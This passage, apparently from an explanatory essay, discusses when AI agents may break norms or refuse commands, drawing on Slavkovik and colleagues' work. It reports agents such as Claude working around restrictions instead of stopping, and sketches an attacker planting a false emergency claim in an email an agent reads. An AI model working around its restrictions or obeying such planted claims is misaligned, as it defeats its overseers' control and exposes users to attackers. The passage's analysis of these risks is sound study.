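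Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested this system, and they assume that the institution never makes mistakes. A designer could test part of it by replaying hypothetical traces, such as one in which the passenger is ill and one in which the taxi only claims that the passenger is ill, but the hard part in practice would be distinguishing the two cases.

### Who should decide

Some researchers want agents to make these decisions themselves. Slavkovik and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and Singh that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to serve. An agent may also not have time to ask a person. For example, a robot guide dog that sees a car running a red light can't wait for someone to approve its refusal to walk.

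The case against letting an agent break norms for good reasons is that its judgment may be poor and other people can manipulate it. If a claim of emergency is enough to suspend a norm, an attacker only has to put that claim in an email the agent reads. Agents also already break restrictions for worse reasons. According to Fortune, Anthropic classed most of its cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent allowed to break norms for good reasons could describe the same behaviour as justified.

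Formal reasoning still requires judgment. In an example by Slavkovik and colleagues, an agent considers posting banned images on a social network, partly to teach people how to examine themselves for breast cancer. It adds up numerical weights for and against each option. The reasons against obeying the ban total 5 and the reasons for obeying it total 4, so the agent concludes that it must protest openly instead. If one reason for obeying weighed one point more, the protest would be acceptable but no longer required. Someone has to choose these weights, and a small error can change the conclusion.

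In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine must give reasons for refusing a user's command, and that people should have the last word in at least some cases, because machines can be wrong. In their scheme, a user can't override a refusal that protects other people, such as workers near an industrial robot, but can override one made on legal or ethical grounds by accepting liability for the result.

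In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because sending them would be wrong. Taken literally, this scheme would let the user order the emails sent by accepting liability, which would do little to protect the victims. The general scheme also lets users override refusals that protect only themselves, which is inconsistent with the paper's discussion of the guide dog.

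For most systems, it seems safer to let a person or a trusted device declare the emergency, as the controllers do for the self-driving car and the mining robot. It also seems safer to reserve the agent's own judgment for cases like the guide dog's, where refusing means stopping and there is no time to ask. The declaration can then be an event in the model, so that a designer can check the agent with and without it. For example, the data platform might let only the hospital's duty officer declare an emergency. The designer could search for traces in which Bob's agent opens X-rays without permission before any emergency has been declared, and could also test whether the agent still notifies Amy within ten steps when the officer has declared one.
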